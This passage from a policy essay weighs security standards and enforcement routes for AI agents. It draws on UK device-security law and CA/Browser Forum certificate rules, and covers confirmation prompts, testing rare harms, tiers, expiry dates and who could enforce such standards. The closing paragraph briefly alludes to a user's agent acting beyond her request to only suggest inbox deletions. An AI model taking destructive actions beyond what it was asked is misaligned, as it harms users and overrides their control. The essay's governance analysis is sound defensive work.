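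The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the Model Context Protocol, grew from 146 members in February to more than 290 by August (Hayes, 2026, *Three Standards Bodies Are Writing the Rules for Agent Infrastructure*). New members include Visa and Wells Fargo, which have to deal with the consequences of bad payments. A few agent vendors are less likely to capture a foundation with a wider membership, but its members are still companies. Ordinary users and small developers would need free seats to be represented.

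### Different settings, and who takes the blame

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers leave many decisions to clients because settings differ. A hospital, a hobbyist and a bank, for example, don't need identical prompts. The device law had a similar but milder problem, as manufacturers were unsure whether it covered products sold to businesses but used by consumers, or gadgets that reach the internet only through another device's Bluetooth connection.

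The three UK duties work for both a doorbell and a baby monitor, because hardly anyone benefits from a guessable password. A floor for agents should likewise consist of requirements that depend as little as possible on the setting. Binding an approval to the exact payment is useful in nearly every setting, but a €50 limit is not.

Confirmation can also shift blame to the user, as when a bank treats every payment that passed its confirmation check as authorised. An agent platform could show a vague prompt, record the click and cite that record if something goes wrong. A common floor could let platforms rely on a confirmation only if the prompt showed the real recipient, amount or files. Liability depends on courts and contracts, though, so a technical standard can't settle it alone.

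The two precedents suggest being careful with any duty that falls on users. Both floors mostly regulate companies and reduce how many security decisions ordinary people have to make. The UK told manufacturers to stop shipping weak passwords instead of asking people to confirm that they accepted them, and Chrome users don't have to judge an issuer's key-handling practices. Confirmation gives users more decisions to make, so it should cover what only they can know, such as whether they want to pay a particular person.

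### Outcomes, tiers and expiry dates

One proposed remedy for several of these objections is to specify the result and leave the method open. The UK combines this approach with specified methods. *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Regulations 2023* (2023) set duties and also give conditions under which a manufacturer counts as compliant, so a small firm can follow a known route without arguing that its own method works.

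A required outcome is only useful if someone can measure it. ETSI requires companies to design AI systems to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures, but no system withstands everything, and ETSI gives no threshold for how much is enough. Vagueness has been a problem even in the Baseline Requirements for certificates. Sectigo says they change so often mainly because parts of earlier drafts turned out to be unclear.

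Rare harm is particularly hard to measure because it takes so many tests. Suppose a standard allowed at most one harmful action in 10,000. By the formula used for the automatic checks in the model rule, a tester would need about 30,000 realistic actions, none of them harmful, to support that limit with 95% confidence, and would have to repeat the test after every significant update. Simulated accounts may make this practical for common actions. For unusual actions, a rule that requires a specific method, such as "hold the transfer until the owner approves", will be easier to test reliably.

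Tiers would let a common floor set stricter requirements for riskier products. Manufacturers welcomed the UK's decision to begin with a few of the 13 guidelines, and OWASP's three levels follow similar logic. But an agent's risk can change in a minute. For example, a user might install a note-taking assistant, which belongs in the lowest tier, and then connect it to their bank. Companies would also have a strong incentive to describe their products as low-risk. Tiers based on actions avoid both problems because the stricter rule applies as soon as the agent tries to make a payment, whatever the product's label. However, the developer of a simple tool would then have to build the strict controls in case a user needs them.

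Expiry dates would stop a weak control from lasting indefinitely. The Forum's retirement of old validation methods shows that this can work. It also saved some effort, since a member planned to withdraw a separate proposal on validation methods partly because several of them were due to be retired anyway. Chrome also uses dates to soften its penalties, usually trusting certificates issued before the deadline until they expire, which gives websites time to switch.

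Setting a date doesn't work when nobody prepares for it, as happened at Firmaprofesional, or when the supporting work isn't ready, as with the EU's postponed high-risk AI rules. If a confirmation rule lapsed after two years, platforms could drop their prompts before anyone had tested an alternative. It would be safer to keep the old requirement in force until a replacement passed the tests, and to require the standards body to publish a review by a fixed date. Old software is harder to deal with. Many programs kept trusting eMudhra's weak keys until users installed an update, and a local agent that nobody updates would likewise keep its old rules.

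### Who could enforce it

| Route | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Fine a company or stop sales | Slow to write, and depends on an active regulator |
| Procurement | Refuse to buy | Doesn't reach personal agents |
| App stores | Refuse to list a product | Users can install software elsewhere |
| Insurers | Refuse cover or charge more | Little data on losses |
| Protocol maintainers | Withhold a mark of conformance | Can't stop a client from running |

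Of these routes, only law can bind every commercial platform in a country. But the UK took six years to move from voluntary guidelines to enforceable duties, and agents changed a great deal in the last six months alone. Legislators would do better to write the stable requirements into law, such as a reporting contact and a usable log, and refer to a separate standard for the list of risky actions. A large maximum fine also doesn't guarantee much inspection, as the device law's lack of visible enforcement shows.

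Procurement can move faster. ETSI's AI baseline requires an organisation that uses an outside provider to check that provider, and recommends making sure the provider follows the standard too, so each buyer passes the requirement down the chain. A government or bank that wrote a confirmation test into its contracts would affect what vendors build for everyone, unless they kept the safer version for business customers. People who run an agent on their own inbox don't have that bargaining power.

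App stores are the closest equivalent to the retailers in the device study, where the results were best. But the same evidence shows that products can bypass those retailers. DSIT found 88% of brands on third-party online marketplaces, which had so many listings that even mapping the market was hard. Users can also install an agent from a code repository with one terminal command, without any app store reviewing it. Apple and Google, which run the biggest app stores, have their own assistants to promote, so developers might reasonably distrust their decisions.

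An insurer could offer a lower premium to companies whose agents keep logs and can undo deletions. That would reward safety without a government specifying the controls. But insurers need to know how much each control reduces losses, and platforms don't yet count harmful actions the same way. Insurers would probably begin with a questionnaire, which could again reward companies for ticking boxes rather than making their agents safer.

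Like the CA/Browser Forum, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol cannot enforce their own rules. They can write requirements and test products, but anyone can build a client from the open specification. The Forum's rules have force because browsers can reject certificates from issuers that break them. Services that hold people's mail, money and code could do something similar for agents by refusing tool calls from client applications that haven't passed a common test.

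Enforcing a security floor for agents is harder than rejecting a certificate for two reasons. First, a mail service can't see whether a client showed its user a prompt, whereas a browser can verify a signature on every connection. An open-source client could also pretend to be an approved one unless the service could reliably identify it, which NIST's work on agent identity may eventually help with. Second, a company like Google, which runs both a mail service and an agent, could use security as a reason to exclude rival agents, so an independent body would have to run the tests and hear appeals.

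Services could also limit untested clients rather than exclude them. A mail provider, for example, could give them read-only access and let only tested clients send and delete mail. Yue's agent could then still have suggested what to remove from her inbox, which was all she had asked it to do.
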